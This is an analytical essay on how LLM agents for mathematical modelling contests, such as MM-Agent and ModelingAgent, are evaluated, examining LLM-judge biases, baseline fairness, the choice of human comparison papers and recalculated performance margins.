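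ModelingAgent's critic module runs on the same model as its other agents, so in the GPT-4o version, GPT-4o wrote the solutions, criticised them and graded the result. This overlap made no visible difference to the scores. If it had given the system an advantage, GPT-4o should have gained more than most models when ModelingAgent replaced the agent with tools. It gained 17.7 points, close to the median of 17.4 for the other six models, whose gains ranged from 4.1 to 27.3.

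However, these comparisons are all between language models. GPT-4o might give higher scores to machine-written prose in general, which would hardly affect the ranking of agents but would raise all of them relative to students. The best check is to have people and the judge grade the same mixture of agents' and students' work. Only Qian and colleagues came close to this, and their judge graded the agent more harshly than the volunteers did. Because the volunteers had so little time, this is only mild evidence against a bias towards machine writing in ModelingJudge. It does not apply to MM-Bench, which used the same model with a different rubric and prompt.

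Polish and length are harder to separate from quality, because good modellers often explain themselves well and a report that covers every requirement may need more pages. But a judge that rewards polish and length directly will also reward an agent for writing fluently about a model that does not work. For example, in the PMCM study, a report with code that could not run scored 8.5 or 9 on every MM-Bench dimension.

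ModelingJudge partly separated presentation from content. It gave QwQ-32B with tools 93.8 for structure, almost as much as the human papers, but only 58.5 for modelling and 55.4 for data. A judge that rewarded good organisation alone would have scored all three highly. Scoring structure separately may help, because the judge can credit presentation there rather than in the other scores.

None of the three studies reports how its scores vary with report length. MM-Agent's example report on the tennis problem has 34 pages, while students are limited to 25. If the judge gives longer reports higher scores, the agent would have an advantage over students. Researchers could measure this effect by adding text to a report without adding any analysis and having the judge score both versions.

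LLM judges can also be too lenient towards weak work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' and experts' judgments of whether research proposals are sound. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. The published scores imply that about 74% of the proposals were unsound, so the model was right about 30% of the time, compared with about 74% for a judge that rejected everything.

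A more aggressive prompt made the same model reject 55.6% of the unsound proposals, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. This shows how much a prompt can change a judge's strictness, although Llama 3.3 is an old model and was judging proposals rather than finished reports. Some of the difference between the PMCM and MM-Bench scores may likewise come from the stricter PMCM prompt.

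Finally, simulated experts may share one another's errors. GPT-4o plays all four of the expert roles whose scores ModelingJudge averages. Averaging works well when graders make unrelated mistakes. With four such graders, the variance of the average error is a quarter of a single grader's. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

(1 + 3*ρ*) / 4

of a single grader's. At *ρ* = 0.8, an invented figure, the result is 0.85, so four roles would be barely more reliable than one.

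Estimating *ρ* directly would require comparing each role's errors, but Qian and colleagues publish only the averages. These still suggest that all four roles scored generously. With DeepSeek-Chat, ModelingAgent averaged 0.92 for modelling, far above the typical range set in the prompt. If one of the four roles had averaged 0.70, the other three would have needed to average more than 0.99. Real experts could also share a bias, but an environmental scientist and a data analyst have at least had different training, whereas the simulated experts differ only in their instructions.

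### How well people agree

Researchers test LLM judges by comparing them with human graders, so the human graders' own reliability limits what these tests can show. The reliability of contest judges is difficult to measure because COMAP's results list the awards but not the marks each judge gave.

COMAP's *The Contest Judging Problem* (1996) shows why it matters that some judges score consistently higher than others. Each judge can read only some of the papers, and COMAP describes two ways to remove the weakest. The judges could discard every paper below a fixed score, or each judge could discard the lowest 30% of the papers they read. With a fixed cutoff of 75, a judge who averages 70 points will discard many papers that a judge who averages 80 would have kept. Discarding the lowest 30% avoids this problem, but a judge who receives an unusually strong pile will have to discard good papers.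 Having more than one person read each paper, as COMAP now does in triage, reduces both kinds of error.

The clearest figures on how consistently people grade modelling reports are the correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 in MM-Agent. They imply that, about a third of the time, two past award winners would disagree about which of two reports is more rigorous. Small differences between systems could therefore depend on who did the grading, even in a study that used only human experts.

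Evidence from a related task suggests that people can reach closer agreement by discussing their scores. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score experiment proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers first scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores.

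Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that they held after discussion and marked as strong. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's preferences with those of the pair they had not spoken to, so the rise cannot come only from partners persuading each other, although part of it comes from leaving out the less confident judgments. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Misreading seems at least as likely with a 25-page contest paper.

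For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with strong preferences and a difference of at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate human agreement on these at 77%, using a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher. A strict researcher may therefore have scored one proposal in a pair and a lenient researcher the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The two sets of pairs differ, but one would expect higher agreement when differences in strictness between researchers are removed.

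The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Its margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so it may have done no better than guessing, and almost all the models were statistically close to chance. The gap between the best model's 60% and people's 77% may also understate the difference, because the models saw both proposals together, which is closer to the setting where researchers reached 83%.

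Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 belong to the 92, it got only about four of the remaining 18 right. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but judges of modelling reports also have to compare answers to the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that AI models in this situation give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. A judge of contest reports with the same habit might prefer a report that carefully addresses each requirement over one with a better model.

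Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. The 92 pairs are too few to establish which model judges best, but the results give no sign that more generally capable models are better at judging research.

A low score on TASTE means that a model disagrees with researchers, and the researchers may be wrong. Nobody had carried out the proposed experiments, so there were no results to show who was right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. A finished modelling report should be easier to judge because it contains equations and results that a grader can check, and the PMCM judge's closer agreement with experts is consistent with this. But the results on TASTE are a reason not to assume that a more capable model is also a better judge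 of reports, even though it may well write better ones.

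## Adapting existing agents as baselines

When Liu and colleagues built MM-Agent, they knew of no other agent for open-ended modelling. To show that its design helped, they adapted three agents from other fields to contest problems. MM-Agent scored higher overall than all three. Its design may well be better, but an adapted agent can also score lower because researchers spent less time on it than on their own agent.

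### How MM-Agent builds a model

MM-Agent orders subtasks by their dependencies. In the tennis problem, it has to measure momentum before it can distinguish it from chance, and the subtask on other settings needs the results of the first three. A shared memory stores the model, code and results of each finished subtask, and the agent retrieves the entries the next one needs.

The library groups its 98 or so methods into 17 families and five broader domains, such as optimisation and prediction. Each entry gives a method's name, core idea and typical uses. To search the library, the agent converts the subtask and the entries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measures how similar they are. Each method then gets the score

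*ω* × (similarity of the method) + (1 − *ω*) × (similarity of its family),

where *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the subtask is to schedule ambulance crews and *ω* is 0.5. With invented similarities of 0.6 for a neural network and 0.2 for its family, the neural network scores 0.40. Linear programming, with 0.5 for the method and 0.6 for its family, scores 0.55 and ranks first. If the library had no families, the neural network would win.

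The critic is prompted to identify only weaknesses. In the tennis example, the first draft was a hidden Markov model, in which a player moves between unobserved states such as "in form" and "out of form". The critic objected that it oversimplified how momentum changes, so the agent moved towards a regime-switching model, whose equations can differ between phases of a match.

The code gets less scrutiny because, according to the programming prompt, other agents will use the results but will not review the code. An equation with a wrong sign could therefore produce the report's numbers without any agent checking it.

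### The borrowed agents

DS-Agent automates data science by case-based reasoning, which means finding a similar problem that someone has already solved and adapting the solution. Liu and colleagues kept this core method and applied it to modelling problems. Agent Laboratory takes a research project through a literature review, experiments and a written report. The adapted version searches the preprint server arXiv for papers on modelling methods and combines those methods into a solution.

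The third agent, ResearchAgent, is harder to identify. The main text describes a system that runs machine learning experiments, but the appendix describes a research idea generator that Liu and colleagues combined with a machine learning agent. The paper's reference list contains a separate work matching each description.

The table gives each agent's overall score out of 10 and its average resource use per problem. "No agent" means the backbone model wrote the report directly.

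| Backbone and agent | Score, 2021–2024 | Score, 2025 | Tokens | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no agent | 6.28 | 6.50 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, DS-Agent | 7.86 | 7.90 | 198,000 | $0.77 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, ResearchAgent | 7.74 | 7.73 | 171,000 | $0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, Agent Laboratory | 7.28 | 7.13 | 746,000 | $2.14 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, MM-Agent | 8.47 | 8.38 | 241,000 | $0.88 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no agent | 6.30 | 6.35 | – | – | – |
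| DeepSeek-R1, DS-Agent | 7.77 | 7.71 | 341,000 | $0.46 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1, ResearchAgent | 7.72 | 7.79 | 222,000 | $0.28 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Agent Laboratory | 7.31 | 7.19 | 974,000 | $0.89 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MM-Agent | 8.85 | 8.92 | 530,000 | $0.56 | 125 |

The paper reports an average of 8.85 for MM-Agent with GPT-4o on the older problems, but the four scores average 8.47. This is probably a mistake, since 8.85 is the correct average for DeepSeek-R1.

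With GPT-4o, Agent Laboratory used three times as many tokens as MM-Agent and still scored lower, so using more tokens does not guarantee a better report. But the two baselines that came closer to MM-Agent used fewer tokens than it did. MM-Agent used 22% more tokens than DS-Agent with GPT-4o and 55% more with DeepSeek-R1, which might have been enough for another round of revision.

The paper includes the prompts for MM-Agent and its graders, but not those for the adapted agents. It doesn't state which solved cases DS-Agent could draw on, and cases from data science would be little help with a forest modelling problem. It also doesn't give the number of revisions each baseline was allowed, or how much work went into tuning its prompts.

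The number of reports behind each average is also unclear. COMAP set six problems in 2025, but six reports with two whole-number scores each cannot average 7.30, which ResearchAgent received on one dimension with GPT-4o. ResearchAgent's four averages fit five reports, and MM-Agent's fit seven. Some agents may have missed a problem or attempted one twice.

In their NeurIPS 2025 main-track paper, Liu and colleagues claim that MM-Agent "significantly outperforms baseline agents". They report one average per agent for each set of problems, with no statistical test and no sign of repeated runs. Chance is unlikely to explain MM-Agent's large lead over plain GPT-4o, but it could more easily explain the lead of about half a point over DS-Agent on a handful of 2025 problems.

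In a further test with Qwen2.5-72B, a weaker open model, MM-Agent scored 8.37, ResearchAgent 7.87 and DS-Agent 7.86. Agent Laboratory has no score because it failed to run, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its reliance on the model's ability to follow instructions. The failure matters to anyone who wants to use Agent Laboratory with Qwen, but it doesn't show how well the agent would model a problem if it ran. An agent can crash over something as small as a command in the wrong format, and the paper describes no attempt at a repair.

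### What could explain the gap

MM-Agent differs from its rivals in many ways. An ablation, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure the effect, can show which differences matter. Liu and colleagues ran three ablations, which together with the main comparison cover some of these differences.

| Possible cause of the gap | Test in the MM-Agent study |
|---|---|
| Backbone model | Isolated: every agent in a comparison uses the same one |
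| Method library | Partly: a flat library replaced the one with families, but no version went without |
| Number of revisions | Partly: one version had no critic loop, but no baseline got extra revisions |
| Tools | None |
| Prompt tuning | None |
| Prompts that resemble the grader's rubric | None |

The remaining ablation replaced the analysis of how subtasks depend on each other with a simpler method, which mainly lowered the score for modelling rigorousness. Removing the critic loop lowered the scores for analysis and practicality. Using the flat library lowered the analysis score and the score for results and bias. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in bar charts, without error bars.

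Removing the critic loop takes away the extra model calls, the chance to revise, and the list of qualities the critic looks for. To test whether that list matters, researchers could keep the same number of revisions and replace the critic's prompt with a general instruction to find and fix mistakes.

The list could matter a lot because it resembles the rubric. The criteria for MM-Agent's critic include rigour, innovation and usefulness for decisions, all of which appear in the grader's questions. The prompt for writing up each subtask is even closer to the rubric. It includes instructions to discuss data bias and model bias and suggest ways to reduce them, and the grader's bias item is whether the report identifies and corrects both.

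With GPT-4o on the 2025 problems, MM-Agent scored 8.43 for result and bias analysis and DS-Agent scored 7.10. This difference accounts for about 70% of MM-Agent's overall lead over DS-Agent. On modelling rigorousness, the dimension closest to soundness, MM-Agent scored 7.21, slightly below DS-Agent's 7.33 and ResearchAgent's 7.30.

The results with DeepSeek-R1 are stronger evidence for MM-Agent. It scored 8.33 for rigorousness on the same problems, while the best adapted agent scored 6.75, and an instruction to discuss bias cannot directly explain a lead on that dimension. Human raters also gave MM-Agent the highest scores on all four dimensions, but they used the same rubric, so prompts that match the rubric could have raised those scores too. An easy check would be to add the instruction about bias to DS-Agent's prompt and measure how much the gap shrinks.

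### ModelingAgent against its own backbone

Qian and colleagues tested each of seven backbone models in three setups rather than using existing agents. In the first, the model wrote a report from a plain prompt with no tools. In the second, it could plan its own work and use every tool in the test environment, including web search, file handling and Python. The third was ModelingAgent, which had the same tools and a fixed division of labour.

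GPT-4o averaged 50.8 out of 100 with the plain prompt, 55.4 with free use of tools and 73.1 inside ModelingAgent. Across the seven models, the median gain was 4.6 points from adding tools and a further 17.7 from adding ModelingAgent's workflow. Testing all three setups separates the effect of the tools from that of the workflow, which MM-Agent's comparison cannot do.

ModelingAgent's workflow still combines many components. One agent proposes ideas using a list of standard methods, so it also has a simple method library. The agents that search for data and implement the model work back and forth, because the equations determine which data they need and the available data limit which equations they can use.

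ModelingAgent's critic scores candidate solutions over a fixed number of rounds, and the highest scorer goes forward. With three candidates and four generations, for example, the system writes 12 versions of an idea, while a tool-using agent might write only one. The paper reports no token counts, so part of the 17.7-point difference could come from making more attempts. A useful additional baseline would let the tool-using agent write several reports, using no more tokens in total than ModelingAgent, and submit the one it judged best.

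Qian and colleagues also report that the critic's scores rise from round to round. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the agent revises its work to satisfy that same critic. In one example, GPT-4o proposed a standard risk assessment and then added Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random scenarios to estimate the range of outcomes. The total score rose from 12 to 14 and the practicality score from 3 to 4, although the critic described the revised method as more complex and in need of specialist tools.

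Both baselines also had the list of requirements that resembles the grader's criteria, but only ModelingAgent had a critic that repeatedly applied such criteria. With GPT-4o, ModelingAgent's largest gain over free tool use was 33 points for innovativeness, which its workflow encourages by prompting for new ideas to replace discarded ones.

### Sci-Mind's comparison with MM-Agent

By March 2026, MM-Agent had become the standard baseline for new agents, and *Sci-Mind* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its own agent with it. The Sci-Mind agent retrieves working code from past solutions as well as descriptions of methods. Two critics then shape the model. The "Theorist" aims for coherent mathematics, and the "Pragmatist" checks whether the data can support it. In one example, the task was to predict how an invasive species spreads across 48 counties. The retrieved cases suggested a differential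 equation for spread over continuous space, but the data recorded only which counties border each other, so the agent switched to a model on a network of counties.

Unlike the MM-Agent study, Jia and colleagues' study reports each rubric score as a mean and standard deviation over three evaluations, and measures code executability, the percentage of solutions whose code runs without errors. With GPT-4o, Sci-Mind averaged 9.14 on MM-Bench's rubric, and 96.4% of its solutions ran. MM-Agent scored 8.43 and 82.0% on the same measures, and DS-Agent scored 7.65 and 68.2%.

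The baselines may not have been rerun for this test. Sci-Mind's table gives MM-Agent 9.15 for analysis, 7.28 for rigorousness, 8.44 for practicality and 8.85 for results. In the original paper, those scores are 9.15, 7.28, 9.00 and 8.44, with an overall score of 8.85. The practicality score seems to have been left out and the next two numbers moved one column to the left. The rows for DS-Agent and for GPT-4o alone match the original with the same shift. New runs would be very unlikely to reproduce 12 numbers to two decimal places, including an overall score of 8.85 that was probably a mistake in the original paper.

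Correcting the columns only reduces Sci-Mind's average lead from 0.71 to 0.67. The bigger problem is that the original scores come from a selection of problems from 2021 to 2024, while Sci-Mind worked on all 111 problems in MM-Bench. Graders may also have been stricter in one study than in the other. The standard deviations are hard to interpret because the paper does not make clear whether each agent solved a problem three times or a judge scored one solution three times. Only repeated solutions would show how much an agent's work varies.

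Sci-Mind's ablations are more informative than MM-Agent's. The score for rigorousness was 7.68 when one model criticised its own work, 7.92 when the debaters shared a goal and 8.92 with the full system. All three versions include criticism, so what the critics look for seems to matter, not just whether there is a critic. Retrieval also had a large effect on the share of solutions that ran, which was 55.2% without retrieval, 65.8% when the agent retrieved only text and 91.5% when it retrieved only code.

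Liu and colleagues also tested MM-Agent on optimisation problems that had known answers and included the equations. Its code ran 99.3% of the time, compared with 89.6% for GPT-4o alone, but it solved only 68.8% of the problems, compared with 66.8%. About three in ten of MM-Agent's programs that ran therefore gave a wrong answer. In an open-ended task, the agent must also choose the equations, so a program that runs can be wrong in more ways.

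### One model in four harnesses

The TB-MathModel study appears to show that the harness, the software around a model, makes almost no difference to the results. Wu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Flash, an inexpensive open model, in four harnesses: opencode, Claude Code, Codex and DeepSeek's own. Its average closeness to the answers in top student papers ranged only from 59.81% to 59.88%. They conclude that their benchmark measures the model far more than the harness.

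The four results are surprisingly close. Each harness's score varied by about 1.2 points between runs, so even if all four were equally good, chance would typically spread their three-run averages over about 1.4 points, 20 times the reported difference. The paper does not explain why they are so close. A secondary index, which measures each task's gain over a baseline run, varied more, from 1.000 to 1.092. The harness may therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others, and these effects may cancel out in the main score.

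Even if the result is right, we can learn little from it about MM-Agent or Sci-Mind. All four harnesses are general programming tools in which a model reads files, writes code, runs it and looks at the output. In this test they also shared one set of Python packages and had no internet access. None has a library of modelling methods or a critic with modelling criteria, so the test does not show whether adding either would help.

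The score also covers only the final numbers, so it would not reflect any improvement in how an agent justifies assumptions or explains results. DeepSeek-Flash is much newer than GPT-4o, and a newer model may plan and check its work without being told to. A specialised workflow would then add less than it did in 2025. To test this, researchers would have to run one current model both in a general harness and in a workflow like MM-Agent's, on the same problems and with the same graders.

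Jia and colleagues come closest to such a test, though with an older model. AutoGen, a general framework in which several agents converse and run code, averaged 7.73 with GPT-4o, compared with 8.43 for MM-Agent. They conclude that general frameworks are not enough for modelling. But AutoGen's score does not appear in the MM-Agent paper, so it must come from new runs, while MM-Agent's score seems to come from the runs in that paper. The 0.7-point gap could partly reflect different problems or a different round of grading.

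### A fairer comparison

Equal effort is the hardest condition to meet, because developers know their own agent best. A team could set aside problems for tuning, such as the 79 MM-Bench problems that the MM-Agent test left unused, and spend the same number of hours improving each agent on them. The team would then freeze every prompt before running the test. Better still, the developers of each baseline could adapt it themselves.

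Wu and colleagues show why the settings need to be fixed in advance. When they had run a model at two levels of reasoning effort, they kept the version with the higher score, which favours any model that got two attempts. The setting can change the score substantially. DeepSeek-Flash scored 59.81% at its normal setting and 48.11% at its maximum, which cost more.

That drop is also a reason not to make every agent spend the same amount, since doing so could harm one that works best with short runs. It would be fairer to give all agents the same upper limit on cost and time, let each decide how much to use, and report scores at several limits. If DS-Agent caught up with MM-Agent when it was allowed 55% more tokens, the original gap would be due more to the budget than to the design.

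Other researchers should be able to see and rerun each adaptation. Wu and colleagues set a good example in TB-MathModel. They describe the software environment, time limits, prompt structure and method of calculating costs, give sample commands for starting the agents, and run every entry three times. They also disclose that in two tasks they reran the recorded scripts to recover results whose file names had a hyphen instead of the required underscore. A study that allows such repairs should allow them for every agent, including one that fails on a particular backbone, as Agent Laboratory did.

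The most useful baseline may also be the simplest, namely the same backbone model as the specialised agent, with code execution, the contest's instructions and enough budget to check and revise its report several times. MM-Agent's plain GPT-4o baseline had no agent software and ModelingAgent's tool-using baseline had no critic loop, so neither quite fills this role. If a specialised agent beat this baseline in repeated runs, under a rubric its developers had not seen, that would be much stronger evidence that its library or division of labour helps.

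## The human papers and the reported margins

MM-Agent's lead of 11.88% over award-winning papers and ModelingAgent's gap of around 10% depend on the students' papers as much as on the agents. If researchers compare their agent with weaker papers, it looks better without having improved.

### How the studies chose their papers

In the MM-Agent study, Liu and colleagues used papers from teams that had earned at least an Honorable Mention. They call this a strong benchmark, but about 73% of the 2,748 papers that met this standard on 2026 problems B, D and E earned only an Honorable Mention, and 12 were Outstanding.

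The choice of award level could matter a great deal. If the quality of contest papers followed a bell curve and the judges ranked them perfectly, the average paper in the top third would be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average entry, and the average paper in the top 0.13% would be about 3.3 better. Real judging is noisier, so the true difference between the two groups is smaller.

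Liu and colleagues do not report the mix of awards among their papers or how they chose the papers. The papers may be better than a random draw from the top third, because researchers can get hold of the best ones. Wu and colleagues, for example, collected eleven Outstanding papers for a single problem. Liu and colleagues also do not report the number of papers, but it may be six for 2025. Each paper has two whole-number scores per dimension, and six papers could produce all four of that year's averages (9.25, 7.42, 8.92 and 6.50). That would be one paper for each of the year's problems, so a single unusually strong or weak paper could noticeably move the human average.

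In the ModelingAgent study, Qian and colleagues compare their agent with what they call top, award-winning human reports. The main text does not give the number of reports or their award level. Of the benchmark's 68 problems, 24 come from contests for school pupils, including three for middle schools. If the human average covers those problems, it combines the work of teenagers with that of undergraduates.

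The set of human papers probably does not include one for every problem. Their average score for structure is 96.30, which 68 scores in steps of 0.05 could not produce, though 23, 27 or 50 scores could, among other numbers. By contrast, 68 such scores could produce the average for 19 of the 21 combinations of model and setup. The human papers and the agents' reports may therefore answer partly different sets of problems, some easier than others.

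Qian and colleagues also removed problems poorly suited to language models, such as those that require measuring distances on a map or reading an unclear image. Removing them makes sense for testing a text-based agent, but students can measure a map, so the comparison leaves out some problems on which they would have had an obvious advantage.

The PMCM study has no human papers. Liu and colleagues put "LLMs vs. Human Experts" in their title and describe the models' understanding of problems as near-expert, but neither the main text nor the appendices contain a score for a human paper. Their three experts helped with the criteria and graded AI reports. "Near-expert" therefore means close to the top of the scale, which assumes that an expert would get nearly full marks.

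That assumption is doubtful for code, where the agents scored 2 to 3 out of 10. The PMCM judge treats anything missing from the report as absent, and students may leave out most of their programs to save space. The agents would be close behind if medal-winning papers scored 4 for code under the same criteria, but far behind if they scored 9. Grading even ten of them would give a rough idea of the gap.

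### Unequal working conditions

Students and agents also worked under different conditions. The table compares MM-Agent with a student team working under COMAP's 2026 rules, which may differ in some details from earlier years' rules.

| Condition | Student team | MM-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 99 hours | 15 minutes with GPT-4o, 125 minutes with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Workers | Up to three students | One language model in several roles |
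| Starting material | The problem statement and any data files | The same problem, already sorted into background, requirements and descriptions of the data |
| Length of report | At most 25 pages, including code | 34 pages in the published example |
| Intended reader | Contest judges, who give weight to a one-page summary | A grader using MM-Bench's rubric |
| Knowledge of the criteria | Old judging commentaries | Prompts that resemble the rubric |

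The students had more time, so MM-Agent's lead, if real, is more impressive for having taken 15 minutes. Most of the other differences favour the agent. For example, a team limited to 25 pages may cut a paragraph on possible biases to make room for a results table. A contest judge might well prefer the table, but the team would lose points for the cut under MM-Bench's rubric.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which recommends ways to compare human-led and agent-led engineering work, advises researchers to count workers, computing time, tokens and human attention as well as elapsed time. MM-Agent's cost of $0.88 per problem covers the model calls but not the work of building the method library and tuning the prompts. The developers could spread that work over many problems, while each student team starts afresh.

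Qian and colleagues also gave ModelingAgent a critic that acts as a mentor. MCM and ICM teams cannot have such help during the contest, so they have to find their own mistakes.

Preparing the papers for an LLM judge could put students at a further disadvantage. If researchers convert students' PDFs to plain text, the judge may receive broken formulas and no charts, and mark the paper down for poor rigour. The PMCM researchers faced the same difficulty with the contest problems. They used a vision model to convert each page, then had people check the symbols, subscripts and matrices by hand. Student papers would need the same care, and a study that grades them should describe how it prepared them.

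### What a good human baseline includes

Researchers in other areas of AI evaluation have begun to write down what a comparison with people should report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. For a human baseline, they ask for

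- a description of the people and how the researchers recruited them
- statistics on their performance and any differences between their test and the AI's
- an account of the conditions in which they worked.

They also ask for a measure of uncertainty and the number of times the AI took the test. A study without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

These questions also apply to modelling contests. The MM-Agent paper gives the minimum award and the human papers' average scores, but not their number, selection or spread. The PMCM study would have to explain why it graded no human papers. Such gaps are common even in the field for which the standard was written. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports by leading AI developers with the standard and finds that they include many of the recommended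 details inconsistently and omit a few entirely.

The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) places baseline calibration and contamination checks before the main test. Researchers who choose human papers after seeing their agent's scores could, even unintentionally, pick a set that makes the agent look better.

Three benchmarks from 2026 include human results collected under controlled conditions. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people then attempted each task with the same time, computing budget and coding assistant as the AI, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt became the baseline.

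*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build AI agents for business users. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible four-hour limit, and could use the coding assistant Claude Code. The researchers compared both attempts with the AI's average over three successful runs. The AI did worse than the stronger person on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead across all attempts.

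The choice between the best and the average attempt can therefore decide who wins. If two people's scores come from the same bell curve, the better score will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Contest awards involve much stronger selection, because judges pick from thousands of entries. A fair summary of MM-Agent or ModelingAgent would compare both the agent's typical report and its best one with student papers from several award levels.

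*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) avoids choosing a single level of human performance. It reports where each AI system's score would have ranked among the 29 teams that made successful submissions in a ten-day data science contest. The teams could use AI tools freely, so the ranking compares AI alone with people who had AI help.

COMAP publishes awards but not marks, so an agent's report on an MCM or ICM problem can't be given an exact rank among the human papers. Researchers could still have GPT-4o grade a sample of papers from every award level, from Successful Participant to Outstanding, which would also test it as a judge. If it gave Outstanding papers clearly higher scores than ordinary ones, its scores would at least agree with the judgments of experienced readers, and an agent's score could be read as roughly Meritorious or roughly Finalist. If its scores did not differ clearly between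 levels, its preference for an agent's report over a student's would be weak evidence that the agent's report was better.

### Recalculating MM-Agent's lead

MM-Agent's headline figure comes from the problems of 2021 to 2024. The human papers average 7.91 out of 10, and MM-Agent with DeepSeek-R1 averages 8.85. The lead is

(8.85 − 7.91) / 7.91 = 11.88%.

The GPT-4o version, whose printed average of 8.85 should probably be 8.47, leads by only 7.1%. The mistake is almost certainly in the average rather than in one of the four scores. If the average were right and one score wrong, the correct score for analysis or practicality would have to be above 10, which the scale does not allow. The correct score for rigorousness would have to be 8.81, or that for results and bias 9.97. Each is higher than DeepSeek-R1's score on the same dimension, yet Liu and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1 brought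 marked gains on those two dimensions.

The mistake affects the paper's main claim, because the abstract combines the 11.88% lead with GPT-4o's time and cost. The correct combinations are 7.1% for 15 minutes and $0.88 with GPT-4o, or 11.88% for 125 minutes and $0.56 with DeepSeek-R1. The abstract of the later NeurIPS version, by Liu and colleagues, still has the wrong combination. (The results table contains a smaller slip too. Agent Laboratory's 2025 scores with GPT-4o average 7.06, not the printed 7.13.)

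The leads also come from different dimensions in different years. The next table gives MM-Agent's score minus the human papers' score.

| Dimension | DeepSeek-R1, 2021–2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | GPT-4o, 2021–2024 | GPT-4o, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis evaluation | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.11 | −0.39 |
| Modelling rigorousness | +2.05 | +0.91 | +1.08 | −0.21 |
| Practicality and scientificity | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.21 | +0.08 |
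| Result and bias analysis | +0.92 | +2.08 | +0.82 | +1.93 |

On the older problems, modelling rigorousness accounts for 55% of DeepSeek-R1's lead. The human papers scored 6.20 on this dimension, lower than all three adapted agents with GPT-4o, even Agent Laboratory, which scored 6.35.

GPT-4o may have been right. An Honorable Mention does not guarantee careful assumptions, and students under time pressure may leave a choice of method unexplained. But the low score could also come from how GPT-4o read the papers. An agent whose prompts ask it to justify each assumption will do so at length, while a team may give the same justification in half a sentence or in a diagram. Since the human raters scored only the agents' reports, the agents' whole lead depends on GPT-4o's judgment of the students' papers.

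In 2025, the human papers scored 7.42 for rigorousness, higher than every adapted agent and slightly higher than MM-Agent with GPT-4o. Their score for result and bias analysis fell from 7.62 to 6.50. MM-Agent's scores on these two dimensions changed by less than 0.1 with either backbone model. The human papers' lead therefore moved from result and bias analysis to rigorousness because their own scores changed.

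For 2025, 58% of MM-Agent's lead with DeepSeek-R1 comes from result and bias analysis, a dimension where the agent's prompts match the rubric. With GPT-4o, its entire lead comes from that dimension, and on the other three dimensions the human papers average 8.53 and the agent 8.36. A lead based on how thoroughly each report discusses bias is little help to a team deciding whose mathematical model to trust.

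DS-Agent's scores are another reason for caution. With GPT-4o, this adapted data science agent averaged 7.86 on the older problems, 0.05 below the human papers. Anyone who accepts these scores as evidence that MM-Agent beat award-winning students should also accept that DS-Agent almost matched them.

### Recalculating ModelingAgent's gap

Qian and colleagues report a gap of around 10% but do not explain how they calculated it. The human papers average 84.63 out of 100. ModelingAgent's scores range from 59.45 with Gemini-2.0-Thinking to 82.42 with DeepSeek-Chat, with a mean of 73.51 across the seven backbone models. The human average is therefore 2.2 points above the best version and 11.1 points above the mean, and the second gap is closer to the reported figure.

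MM-Agent's headline figure thus comes from its better backbone model, while ModelingAgent's seems to describe a typical one. The next table compares the two agents on the same basis, with percentages relative to the human average.

| Comparison | Human papers | Agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Agent, DeepSeek-R1, 2021–2024 | 7.91 | 8.85 | +11.9% |
| MM-Agent, GPT-4o, 2021–2024 | 7.91 | 8.47 | +7.1% |
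| MM-Agent, DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 8.02 | 8.92 | +11.2% |
| MM-Agent, GPT-4o, 2025 | 8.02 | 8.38 | +4.5% |
| ModelingAgent, DeepSeek-Chat | 84.63 | 82.42 | −2.6% |
| ModelingAgent, GPT-4o | 84.63 | 73.08 | −13.6% |
| ModelingAgent, mean of seven models | 84.63 | 73.51 | −13.1% |

The conflict is smaller when each agent uses its best backbone model, because ModelingAgent then nearly matches the students. With GPT-4o as both backbone model and judge, the conflict is as large as the headlines suggest, with the students losing to one agent by 7.1% and beating the other by 13.6%. The choice of language model cannot explain that difference.

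The percentages are only a rough guide because they depend on where a scale starts. If MM-Bench's scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, every score would drop by one point and DeepSeek-R1's lead would rise from 11.9% to 13.6%, though the reports would be no different. Differences in points, with the scale stated, are safer to quote.

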